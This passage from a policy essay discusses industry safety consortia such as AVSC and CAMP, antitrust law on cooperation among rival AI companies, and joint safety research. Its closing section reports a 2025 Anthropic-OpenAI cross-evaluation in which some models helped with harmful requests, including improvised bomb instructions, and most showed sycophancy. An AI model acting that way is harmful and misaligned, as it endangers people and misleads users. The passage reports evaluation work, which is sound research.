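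AVSC is still active. It publishes free documents that it calls best practices, and companies decide for themselves whether to follow them.

| Date | Subject of the document |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | Selecting, training and supervising the people who sit in test cars |
| April 2020 | Describing the conditions a car is designed for |
| July 2020 | Letting passengers stop the car in an emergency |
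| November 2021 | Evaluating how well a car handles driving situations |
| July 2023 | Monitoring and improving cars after release |
| October 2025 | Judging the evidence behind a company's safety claims |
| December 2025 | Terms for the ways a driverless car can come to a stop |
| August 2026 | Training the staff who help driverless cars remotely |

Some of this work clearly benefits from a common approach. Firefighters need to know how to deal with a driverless car whichever company owns it, and AVSC's guidance on this builds on earlier work by CAMP. Outsiders can also use the documents to check a company's practices. In 2021 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Argo AI and found that its selection, training and supervision of test drivers met AVSC's recommendations. The documents' influence on companies in general is harder to judge. AVSC's *Outcomes and Impact* reports who downloads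 them, with government accounting for 12 percent, but download figures don't show whether anyone changed a car as a result.

### What the members shared

AVSC's members seem to have shared principles, procedures and some experience, while keeping their technology and driving data to themselves. They agree on why a subject matters and what to recommend, but each developer decides how to follow the recommendations. A Transportation Research Board conference notice describes "100% consensus" on the practices, but different ways of carrying them out.

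Members may tell each other more in private, since AVSC's *Who We Are* mentions a commitment to share lessons learned. But the original priority of data sharing had become more modest by December 2019, when AVSC said its members were working on principles for collecting, protecting and sharing data. Its publications mention no common pool of driving data.

AVSC hardly qualifies as a research consortium, because its published work consists mainly of vocabulary and advice on processes. Its guide to safety inspections, for example, helps each company write its own inspection procedure. CAMP's members, like AVSC's, kept their designs private, but they ran experiments together and produced tests that a device could fail.

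A likely reason for this caution is that companies see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports this view from interviews with twelve employees of automated driving companies who worked with records of crashes and near-crashes. These records are valuable because driving software can fail badly on rare events, but they are expensive to prepare and can reveal how a company builds and trains its software. Teams found them difficult to share even within one company. The paper concludes that a lack of incentives limits sharing more than a lack of tools does.

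Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common this view is, and the study was not specifically about AVSC. But it fits AVSC's record. It also points to a possible compromise, described in Robohub's *Why companies don't share AV crash data and how they could*. Companies could turn dangerous situations, such as pedestrians approaching from one side while vehicles approach from the other, into "exam questions" for one another's cars. They would share the situation but keep their video and software private.

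### What filled the gap

In June 2021, NHTSA began ordering companies to report crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. Fodouop criticizes the order for collecting data without imposing any safety requirements. He also points out that an automated car can record a terabyte of data in under an hour, while NHTSA asked companies to describe crashes in a text box on a form.

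The order still let NHTSA fine companies for incomplete crash reports, a power AVSC lacked. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company that was then an AVSC member, hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then pulled toward the side of the road with her trapped underneath. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, which later fined the company $1.5 million.

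Companies also published their own safety studies. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers, and reported 92 percent fewer injury claims. The result is encouraging, but it depends on which human drivers the researchers choose for comparison. The study also covers too few miles to show much about deaths. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so human drivers would be expected to cause less than one death over that distance.

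Rival studies are hard to compare because companies choose their own measures. AutoVision News (2023) said the industry had no consistent way to report safety performance. By then, AVSC had published a method for setting safety thresholds based on human driving. A parallel group at the engineering association IEEE (2026) has written a standard on what an automated car should assume about other road users. The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators attend only occasionally, as observers.

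Federal policy since 2025 has mostly concerned reporting requirements and old rules that hinder driverless cars. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a voluntary program that would offer companies a route to exemptions if they accepted more oversight. That June a looser version of the crash-reporting order took effect, giving companies more time to report serious crashes. In September NHTSA announced plans to revise standards that assume a human driver, such as those for windshield wipers.

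None of these steps settled how well an automated car has to drive. Panelists at a public meeting held by NHTSA (2026) were still discussing suitable benchmarks and measures. *State of U.S. Automated Vehicle Policy*, a review for the District of Columbia's transportation department (DDOT, 2026), still found a need for compatible federal and state rules.

### Koopman's case for redefining safety

Agreeing on a test is especially hard when the meaning of "safe" is in doubt. Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, argue that the definitions in the car industry's standards don't fit driverless cars. ISO 26262, the main older standard, treats hazards as the result of malfunctioning parts, which implies that a car is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended.

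*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses robotaxis in San Francisco as a counterexample. When a robotaxi met a situation it couldn't handle, it might stop in the road to avoid a crash, but this could block a fire engine and make other people less safe. The fire department reported 74 cases of interference by robotaxis.

A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise from limited sensors or from situations the designers did not foresee. But Koopman and Widen object that it depends on developers finding enough of the dangerous situations before release. They may not find enough if most of the remaining danger comes from a very large number of extremely rare situations. Older definitions also rely on a human driver to notice when conditions are unsuitable. An automated car has to detect this itself, even though its training may not have included those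 conditions.

Koopman and Widen also reject the idea that a car is safe enough if it causes less harm overall than a human driver. If automated cars halved total road deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, many people would reasonably object. Koopman and Widen would therefore define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which low overall risk is only one. Others might protect particular groups or require the car to obey traffic law. The developer would have to show, with evidence, that the car met all of them throughout its life.

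The examples show convincingly that avoiding crashes is too narrow a goal. However, the paper does not show that cars built to the new definitions would cause less harm, and Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make all the same mistakes. A broader definition would also still allow joint testing. For example, they suggest requiring a robotaxi to leave the traffic lane when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, and companies could test that on a track.

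The definition matters more for deciding who should choose the tests. CAMP's members could decide among themselves when a warning became annoying, because they could study the drivers who would hear it, but robotaxi companies can't properly decide on their own how much delay a fire department should accept. AVSC's members are companies, so it would need outside help to set such constraints.

### Other explanations

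Learned software may not be the main reason that AVSC did less than CAMP. New entrants such as Waymo and Zoox, which had no history of joint research with the carmakers, could have made deeper cooperation harder. But they don't explain why AVSC published guidelines instead of doing joint research, because three CAMP veterans founded it and it published its first best practice more than three years before Waymo joined.

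The commercial stakes were also much larger. In 2019 Volkswagen alone put $2.6 billion into Argo AI, more than a hundred times the cost of CAMP's three projects from 2001. The savings from joint research look small beside that investment. The effect of these stakes is hard to separate from the effect of the technology, though, because companies invested so much partly to gain knowledge that joint research would have required them to share.

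Weak regulation probably mattered too. CAMP's members knew that NHTSA might use their tests. For automated driving, Fodouop says NHTSA took a wait-and-see approach, partly because it had once set a truck brake standard before the technology was ready. NHTSA asked AVSC to comment on some of NHTSA's own studies (Uhrinek, 2024), but no rule was planned, so companies had less reason to develop a joint test.

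Cooperation on driver-assistance systems supports this explanation. During the same years, carmakers gave data to PARTS, which had a neutral manager and federal money. Many automatic braking systems use learned software to recognize pedestrians, and companies still accept common tests for them, so learned software doesn't by itself prevent cooperation. But information about which cars have automatic braking is less sensitive than the data used to train an automated driver, so PARTS doesn't prove that better regulation would have been enough.

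### How much AVSC can tell us about AI companies

AI companies share most of the conditions that could explain AVSC's limited role. They sell products built on learned software, update them often, and have invested far more than carmakers did in CAMP. AVSC's record suggests that such companies can agree on vocabulary, staff training and standards of evidence even when they don't share their data. It also suggests that successful joint research doesn't guarantee more of it once the subject is the product itself.

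We can't tell from automated driving how AI companies would respond to a regulator that needed joint tests and helped pay for them, because automated driving companies had no such regulator. AI companies may also be more willing to cooperate than automated driving companies in some ways. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's publications describe nothing similar between robotaxi companies.

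The measures that partly made up for the lack of joint research on cars would also work less well for AI. A car crash is usually obvious, and researchers can divide the number of crashes by the miles driven. Many harms from AI are not obvious, and conversations and tasks vary too much to be counted like miles. Ordering companies to report incidents would therefore reveal some of the harm, but not which company's model was safer.

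## Does the carmakers' record help or hurt AI companies under antitrust law?

AI companies that wanted to do more together than AVSC's members did would have to satisfy antitrust law. Their lawyers could cite CAMP as an example of rivals researching safety together with government support. A plaintiff's lawyers could answer with two cases from the same industry in which technical cooperation seems to have held back protection. General Motors and Ford, which founded CAMP, were defendants in the earlier case.

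### The smog case of 1969

By the early 1950s, scientists had linked the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust. The American carmakers responded in 1953 with a joint program on pollution control, which they ran through their trade association. In 1955 they agreed to let one another use patents on pollution-control devices without paying royalties, so a company that invented a better device would gain little advantage over its rivals.

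In January 1969 the Department of Justice sued the association along with General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had used the program to avoid competing over cleaner cars. According to the complaint, they had agreed to install new devices only on dates they all accepted, to publicize advances only as a group, and to assess outside inventors' patents jointly.

In its complaint, the government described several delays, including one in adopting positive crankcase ventilation, a simple device that sends gases leaking past the pistons back into the engine to be burned. The government said that carmakers could have installed it nationwide in 1962 models and that some were willing to, but that they agreed to wait until 1963.

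The government also alleged that in early 1964 the companies agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 models. But state law made the controls compulsory once California had approved at least two devices, and that June it approved four from outside manufacturers. The requirement would apply to 1966 models, and within months the carmakers announced that they would have their own controls ready for those models. They could probably have moved faster all along, although the deadline may have forced them to accept designs they would have preferred to improve.

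The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement barred them from agreeing on when to install pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about applied research on them. It also required them to license the patents covered by their 1955 agreement to anyone for free. They could still share basic research, such as studies of the causes and effects of pollution. The distinction between basic and applied research would be hard to apply to AI, where researchers can learn from the same experiment why a model misbehaves and how to train a better one.

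Antitrust law did little for people who breathed the smog or lost money because of it. In 1973 a federal appeals court rejected farmers' claims for damages over crops harmed by smog, because the farmers did not take part in the market where competition had allegedly failed.

### The European diesel decision of 2021

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, established more in its case against German carmakers. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had held regular technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust. Their system sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to help turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills.

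Between 2009 and 2014 the companies agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also shared an estimate of average AdBlue consumption. Each company could therefore be confident that its rivals would not clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, even though they all had the technology to do so.

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, €875 million in total. Daimler would have owed about €727 million but paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. All three admitted taking part. The Commission had never before treated an agreement purely about technical development, without any price-fixing, as a cartel. Because it judged the agreement unlawful by its nature, it did not have to prove the effects, and the decision doesn't establish how much extra pollution resulted.

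The Commission also told the companies that it accepted their cooperation on standardizing the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discussing quality standards for the fluid, and developing a common software platform for dosing it. The software platform was applied research on a working product. Each carmaker still had to decide for itself how thoroughly to clean its exhaust.

AI companies could follow the same division. Several might develop a filter for dangerous requests together, while each chose its own settings. If they agreed that nobody would filter more strictly than the law required, they would repeat the German carmakers' offense. The decision gives no general protection to companies that merely comply with the law, which is a particular warning for AI companies in the United States, where the law requires little.

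### What the Cooperative Research Act protects

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984, partly because it feared that antitrust law was discouraging American companies from doing research together while their Japanese competitors did so. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993. The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so it would probably cover joint evaluations of AI models.

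Courts judge any venture that meets the act's definition under the rule of reason, whether or not it registers, and they must consider competition in research as well as in finished products. To get further protection, the partners must notify both federal antitrust agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, naming the members and describing the venture's nature and objectives. The government then publishes a notice.

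| | Ordinary agreement between rivals | Registered research venture |
|---|---|---|
| Can a court condemn it without weighing its benefits? | Yes, if it fixes prices or does something similar | No |
| What can a private plaintiff win? | Three times the loss | The loss itself, with interest |
| Can the government sue? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a court order the companies to stop? | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an unlawful agreement cost ten million subscribers $20 each, or $200 million in total. In an ordinary case they could win $600 million and collect all of it from one defendant. Against a registered venture they could win $200 million plus interest. That difference matters to a company that expects to save a few million dollars through joint research. The act also lets a court make a plaintiff who brings a frivolous case pay the venture's legal costs, which antitrust defendants normally cannot recover.

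Registration protects only the research described in the notice. The act's definition excludes exchanges of information about costs, prices, sales or marketing that the research does not reasonably require. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture or how they sell products they developed on their own. If AI companies registered a project on evaluations and then promised one another not to train larger models, registration would not protect that promise.

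Some restrictions are lawful because a joint project could not work without them. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* explains that American courts distinguish a "naked" agreement between rivals from an "ancillary" one, which supports the purpose of a legitimate collaboration. A rule that partners may not use one another's unreleased test results to train their own models would probably count as ancillary. An agreement to delay those models would be much harder to defend, because companies can test models together without it.

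### Why the danger of competition is no defense

AI companies might argue that racing one another is dangerous and that an agreement to race less protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, and that people could be hurt when the resulting structures failed.

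The Court did not need to decide whether that was true, because under the rule of reason a court asks only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition. The Court wrote that "the statutory policy precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad." Congress had settled that question in the Sherman Act, and an industry that wanted an exception had to ask Congress for one. The Court added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the act.

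Under the ruling, companies can still mention safety in their defense. Customers can seldom judge for themselves how safe an AI model is, so a common test could help them choose and push companies to improve. A court can count that as a benefit to competition. The ruling does exclude the argument that customers would choose something dangerous if companies competed freely for their business.

But competition does much less for people who aren't the company's customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Under *Professional Engineers*, that problem is for Congress to solve, and the companies may not correct it by restricting competition among themselves.

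Some lawyers think courts have more freedom than this. In 1993 a federal appeals court told a trial court to take seriously the social benefits of a financial aid agreement among leading universities, including better access for poorer students. The case is a weak precedent for companies that want to delay products, because it involved charities helping students. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes an antitrust expert who thinks *Professional Engineers* arguably rules out weighing safety against lost competition at all.

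### Shared test methods

CAMP's record helps AI companies most when they want to develop tests together. A test method leaves each company free to decide how to build its product and when to sell it. CAMP's procedures also made competition easier, because carmakers could try different sensors and compare the results.

The legal risk grows when companies use a common test to decide who may sell. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association denied its seal of approval to a gas burner, and gas companies refused to supply gas to customers who used it. The burner's manufacturer claimed that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors had helped run them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. AI companies would face a similar claim if cloud providers refused to host any model that failed the consortium's evaluation.

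Companies can also abuse a respectable standards body. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited new members to an association that wrote an influential safety code. The recruits helped vote down a proposal to allow plastic pipes, 394 to 390. A manufacturer of plastic pipes won $3.8 million in damages, which antitrust law tripled. The steel companies had argued that plastic pipes were a fire hazard, and some of them may have believed it, but they won the vote by packing the meeting.

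AI tests would be harder to defend against such claims than CAMP's published procedures, because many of the questions would have to stay secret. A company whose model failed could suspect that its rivals had chosen questions that favored their own models, and it could cite the experiment by Stanovsky and colleagues on harmless rewording as evidence. The consortium could reduce the risk by having an independent body hold the questions and review disputed results.

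Joint testing can also reveal too much to competitors. CAMP's research was meant to come years before deployment, but AI companies would want to test models weeks before release, when a rival could learn from the results what the next product does well and roughly when it will appear. An article on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' commentary, treats discussions of capabilities and release timing as legally riskier than exchanges about vulnerabilities and defenses. An independent tester could return each company's results only to that company, much as MITRE does for carmakers in PARTS.

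### Shared dual-use techniques

Customers can also benefit quickly if companies share a dual-use technique, because every company's model improves and smaller developers may catch up. The antitrust concern is that the companies will stop competing to find the next technique, because none can gain much by finding it first. The Department of Justice made the same complaint about the carmakers' free exchange of patents.

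A training method is much harder to separate from the product than CAMP's warning tests were. A consortium of most frontier companies could therefore end competition in the research that matters most to their customers, and the Cooperative Research Act requires courts to consider competition in research. A plaintiff's economist could also cite d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which rivals do less research when they coordinate if little of the benefit spills over from one company to another.

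The federal guidelines in effect from 2000 to 2024 made antitrust enforcement somewhat predictable. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration whose members together had at most 20 percent of each affected market. The guidelines also protected joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means and incentive to do similar work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would exceed 20 percent of any plausible market for frontier models. They might have met the research test for work on filters, which many groups can do, but not for training methods that only a few companies can afford to try.

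Their lawyers would therefore want each member to remain free to use other methods and the consortium to license its results to outsiders on reasonable terms. Both conditions make membership less attractive. An AI company that has to license a valuable technique to outsiders may prefer to develop it alone.

### Project Glasswing and the companies left out

A consortium can also harm competition through its choice of members. CAMP had little trouble with this because other carmakers could join and outsiders could read its reports, but open admission would be dangerous for some AI research.

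Anthropic faced this problem with Project Glasswing, which it announced in April 2026. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was so good at finding security flaws in software that Anthropic decided against a general release. Instead, it gave selected organizations access so they could find and fix flaws before attackers did. The launch partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted about 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, and offered participants up to $100 million in free use.

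An antitrust case against the project would probably be weak, because a company acting alone has wide freedom to choose its customers and, judging by the announcement, Anthropic chose the participants itself. A bank that competes with JPMorgan Chase, or a security company that competes with CrowdStrike, could still fairly say that the project put it at a disadvantage. But outsiders benefit too, because a repaired operating system or browser protects everybody who uses it.

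The analysis would change if the participants decided together whom to admit. Under *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), courts normally weigh the reasons for excluding a company from a joint venture, but they may condemn the exclusion without a full inquiry if the venture has market power or controls something competitors need. A model that finds flaws no other model can find might count as something competitors need, at least until rival models catch up. That might take only months, but access is most valuable during that time.

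The participants would have a good reason to exclude some applicants, since admitting anyone who paid would let in attackers. Written security requirements that apply equally to large and small banks would be much easier to defend than a list of invited companies. An independent body could decide disputed applications and test software for organizations that cannot safely have the model.

### Limits on the pace of development

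Of these arrangements, an agreement to slow AI development most resembles the smog case, because rivals would jointly decide how fast to release new technology. The AI companies' purpose would be different, since they would hold back dangerous capabilities until safeguards were ready, whereas the carmakers allegedly held back devices that protected people. But under *Professional Engineers*, a good purpose would not be enough to make the agreement lawful.

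The carmakers' 2016 promise on automatic braking is a better precedent for some joint commitments. It set a deadline for installing a safety device, so any company could install it sooner, whereas the 1969 complaint alleged that carmakers had agreed not to act before certain dates. AI companies that promised to add a particular protection by a certain date would be in a similar position to the carmakers in 2016. A promise not to release a stronger model before a certain date would be much closer to the conduct alleged in 1969.

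A company can decide on its own to slow down. It can also publish which test results would make it stop, and follow that policy whatever its rivals do. The antitrust risk arises when its commitment depends on theirs. If four companies each announce that they will pause provided the others do, a court might infer an agreement from the announcements.

Companies may also ask the government to limit the pace for everyone. The Supreme Court protects joint appeals to Congress and regulators even when the resulting law would reduce competition. But an official's encouragement does not make a private agreement lawful. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline, the Court said the companies would have had no immunity even if government employees had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it. NHTSA could avoid this problem for cars by ordering every carmaker to install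 the same equipment, so the companies did not need a private agreement.

### Amodei's waiver and the reply from antitrust officials

These questions became a public dispute on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluation of AI companies and coordination on the pace of progress. In the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) quotes his view that the government should mediate discussions between the companies "or at least enable" them. Amodei wrote that the government need not take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations."

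Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace itself and welcomed federal safety requirements, but wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin. He and Amodei may have had different activities in mind. A company can open itself to outside evaluators without agreeing with its rivals on speed, whereas Amodei also wanted rivals to discuss limits on progress.

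Accounts also differ on how broad an exemption the companies want. Amodei called his waiver narrow. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The difference could matter greatly in law, because a waiver for conversations would not necessarily protect an agreement that came out of them.

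Current and former antitrust officials were skeptical of any exemption, as Mondaq's article records:

- Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers.
- Stanley Woodward, who temporarily runs the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work. He promised a meeting to any frontier AI company with a specific concern.
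- Lina Khan, Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products and contain no exception for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it.

Ferguson also doubted that the companies were sincere in seeking more regulation and an exemption at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies shared his worry about newcomers. The Chinese state newspaper China Daily also complained of exclusion, describing the plan as a club whose rules came before its guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face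 antitrust lawsuit*.

The officials are persuasive about shared tests and warnings of security flaws, but their answer doesn't settle how fast companies should move. Kanter also said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, which Amodei disputes. Existing law leaves a careful company free to slow down but doesn't protect it from losing customers and investors to a faster rival. The officials could reply that Congress should impose the same limits on everyone. That reply would follow *Professional Engineers*, although Congress had passed no such law by the start of December.

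### The Senate's exemption and the Chamber's experts

Members of Congress were already discussing an exemption before Amodei's essay. In August, Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) discussed a proposed bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. Gold (2026) then reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies earlier in negotiations over the annual defense policy bill. The proposal is linked to Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat.

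The exemption had not become law through the defense bill by early November. The House had passed its version, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed 50–46 in July and the debate had still not begun, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate was expected to return to the bill after the midterm elections.

The same bill concerns the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, an example of a narrow antitrust exemption. The act lets private companies exchange technical signs of an attack, and defenses against it, without violating federal antitrust law. It doesn't let them agree on prices or divide up customers. Under its last extension, the act expires on December 11, 2026, but the House version would extend it through 2035. A similar exemption for AI could cover sharing a newly found way to defeat a model's refusals,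 but probably not an agreement about when to release the next model.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November panel opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One said that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, which fits the steel-pipe case. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. At least one respondent accepted that explicit coordination might need an exemption or guidance, and another preferred direct regulation because AI companies' incentives could not be relied on to protect the public. The panel's resistance to special treatment for AI companies is notable because the Chamber is a business lobby, but the panelists were invited and may not represent the views of their profession.

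### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that antitrust law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous." That argument is close to the holding in *Professional Engineers*. Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'* reports that the subscribers do not object to companies slowing down individually.

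Much of the case rests on what the executives said in public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint uses both Amodei's remark about a waiver and Altman's reply. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, describes other evidence, including that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour of the essay and that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also endorsed the proposal. The complaint also alleges that company representatives had met in a working group since July, and that an OpenAI executive confirmed on September 15 that his company, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

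Public praise for an idea is weak evidence of a commitment to carry it out. The alleged working group could matter more, depending on what its members discussed. The plaintiffs would have a much stronger case if members compared release dates or planned computing budgets than if they compared methods for containing rogue agents, which would make their meetings resemble CAMP's.

The plaintiffs also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them. They argue that subscribers pay partly for continuing improvements, so slower improvement at the same monthly price amounts to an overcharge. But they concede that no effect on products has appeared yet, because the alleged agreement is so recent. They say the agreement has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models, and they want an injunction against it as well as triple damages.

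Courts have recently been strict about claims of lost innovation. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back better search products, because the consumers had no evidence that such products would otherwise have existed. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that another court dismissed Michigan's suit accusing oil companies of conspiring to delay renewable energy. That court found most of the alleged harms too indirect and found too little legal support for the claim of reduced innovation.

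The AI subscribers are closer to the alleged harm than Michigan was, because they buy the product directly. They would still have to estimate how good the next model would have been without an agreement, though the companies' own forecasts might help.

Levine reported that, as of October 3, the companies had not answered the complaint and their responses were due in mid-October. Legal 500's November 8 account mentions no ruling. The first case conference is set for December 23, 2026, so the courts are unlikely to decide soon how far AI companies may cooperate.

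### The missing guidelines

Better guidance from the agencies might reduce the uncertainty before then. The withdrawn 2000 guidelines explained how officials weighed the benefits and harms of joint research, production and purchasing. The agencies said in December 2024 that the guidelines no longer reflected court decisions or modern business methods, according to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*. Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. In February 2026 he said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark," and he and the Justice Department opened an inquiry into a replacement, taking comments until April 24.

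The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement seems to have appeared by the Chamber's November panel. The Justice Department is also considering guidance specifically on AI safety. Woodward has suggested the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cyber threat information as a model, although it wasn't written for agreements about how fast to develop AI.

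AI companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter without waiting for general guidelines. They describe a planned project, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Common test methods would be a sensible subject for a first request, since the project would resemble CAMP's work and require no promise about future models.

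Neither a letter nor new guidelines would stop private parties, such as subscribers, from suing over a project that the government had approved. Courts may find the agencies' views persuasive but don't have to follow them. Those views can also change with the agencies' leaders. Skadden notes that the Antitrust Division has had no permanent head for months, and President Trump's nominee, Adam Candeub, was still waiting for a Senate vote in late November.

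## Which AI safety research would still suit a consortium of this kind?

Antitrust law allows AI companies to do some joint safety research, but a lawful project can still be unsuitable for a consortium. It may reveal secrets, make every partner's models more capable, or become outdated before it ends. Researchers have tried to sort safety research by risks like these, though with rival countries in mind.

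### What rival countries could research together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers what research countries such as the United States and China might do together, and identifies four risks. Joint work might advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities, or help one rival in particular. It might also expose secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in software that both sides use.

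| | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival advance | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

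These ratings are judgments, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare how much good each kind of research would do.

Verification means checking a claim already made about an AI system, such as that a given model learned from a given dataset, rather than conducting an open-ended investigation into what data it learned from. Because the partners choose the claims in advance, they can limit what they learn about each other. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector who counts the chips in a data center still sees how the owner guards it. A partner could also build a secret way to cheat into a shared tool, though publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would make that harder.

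Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for what a company should do when a test reveals a dangerous ability. They mostly record what everyone already knows, so they carry little risk but add less knowledge than an experiment would.

Evaluations are riskier because testers have to draw out a model's full abilities to learn how much harm it could do, and the techniques for that can also improve a product. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have that instruction built in. A good test of a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to create that ability, because it measures their progress. Tests involving biological weapons or hacking draw on sensitive expert knowledge as well. The risk depends heavily on the subject of the evaluation, and a test of whether a model makes biased statements has few of these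 problems.

### What changes when the rivals are companies

American AI companies are subject to the same courts, so one that sabotaged a joint tool could be sued. They also have fewer military secrets to lose than governments do. But they compete for the same customers and can lose them within weeks when a rival's model improves slightly, so the risk they fear most is probably helping a rival.

Protocols are legally riskier for companies than for governments. Governments can agree on which models are too risky to release, but if companies did the same, a developer they excluded could sue them, as the maker of plastic pipes sued the steel-pipe companies.

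Evaluations are easier when the model is already on sale, because a company that tests a rival's released model sees little that it couldn't see as a paying customer. Unsurprisingly, the best-documented joint exercise between two frontier AI companies was an evaluation of released models.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They ran the tests through the companies' developer APIs, and each company relaxed some of the filters that would have blocked the tests. They exchanged results before publishing them on August 27.

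*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A Claude model played the user in thousands of simulated conversations, many dozens of turns long, and another scored the replies, usually without being given the name of the model that wrote them. Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests, including requests for instructions for improvised bombs, and a simple direct request was often enough. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

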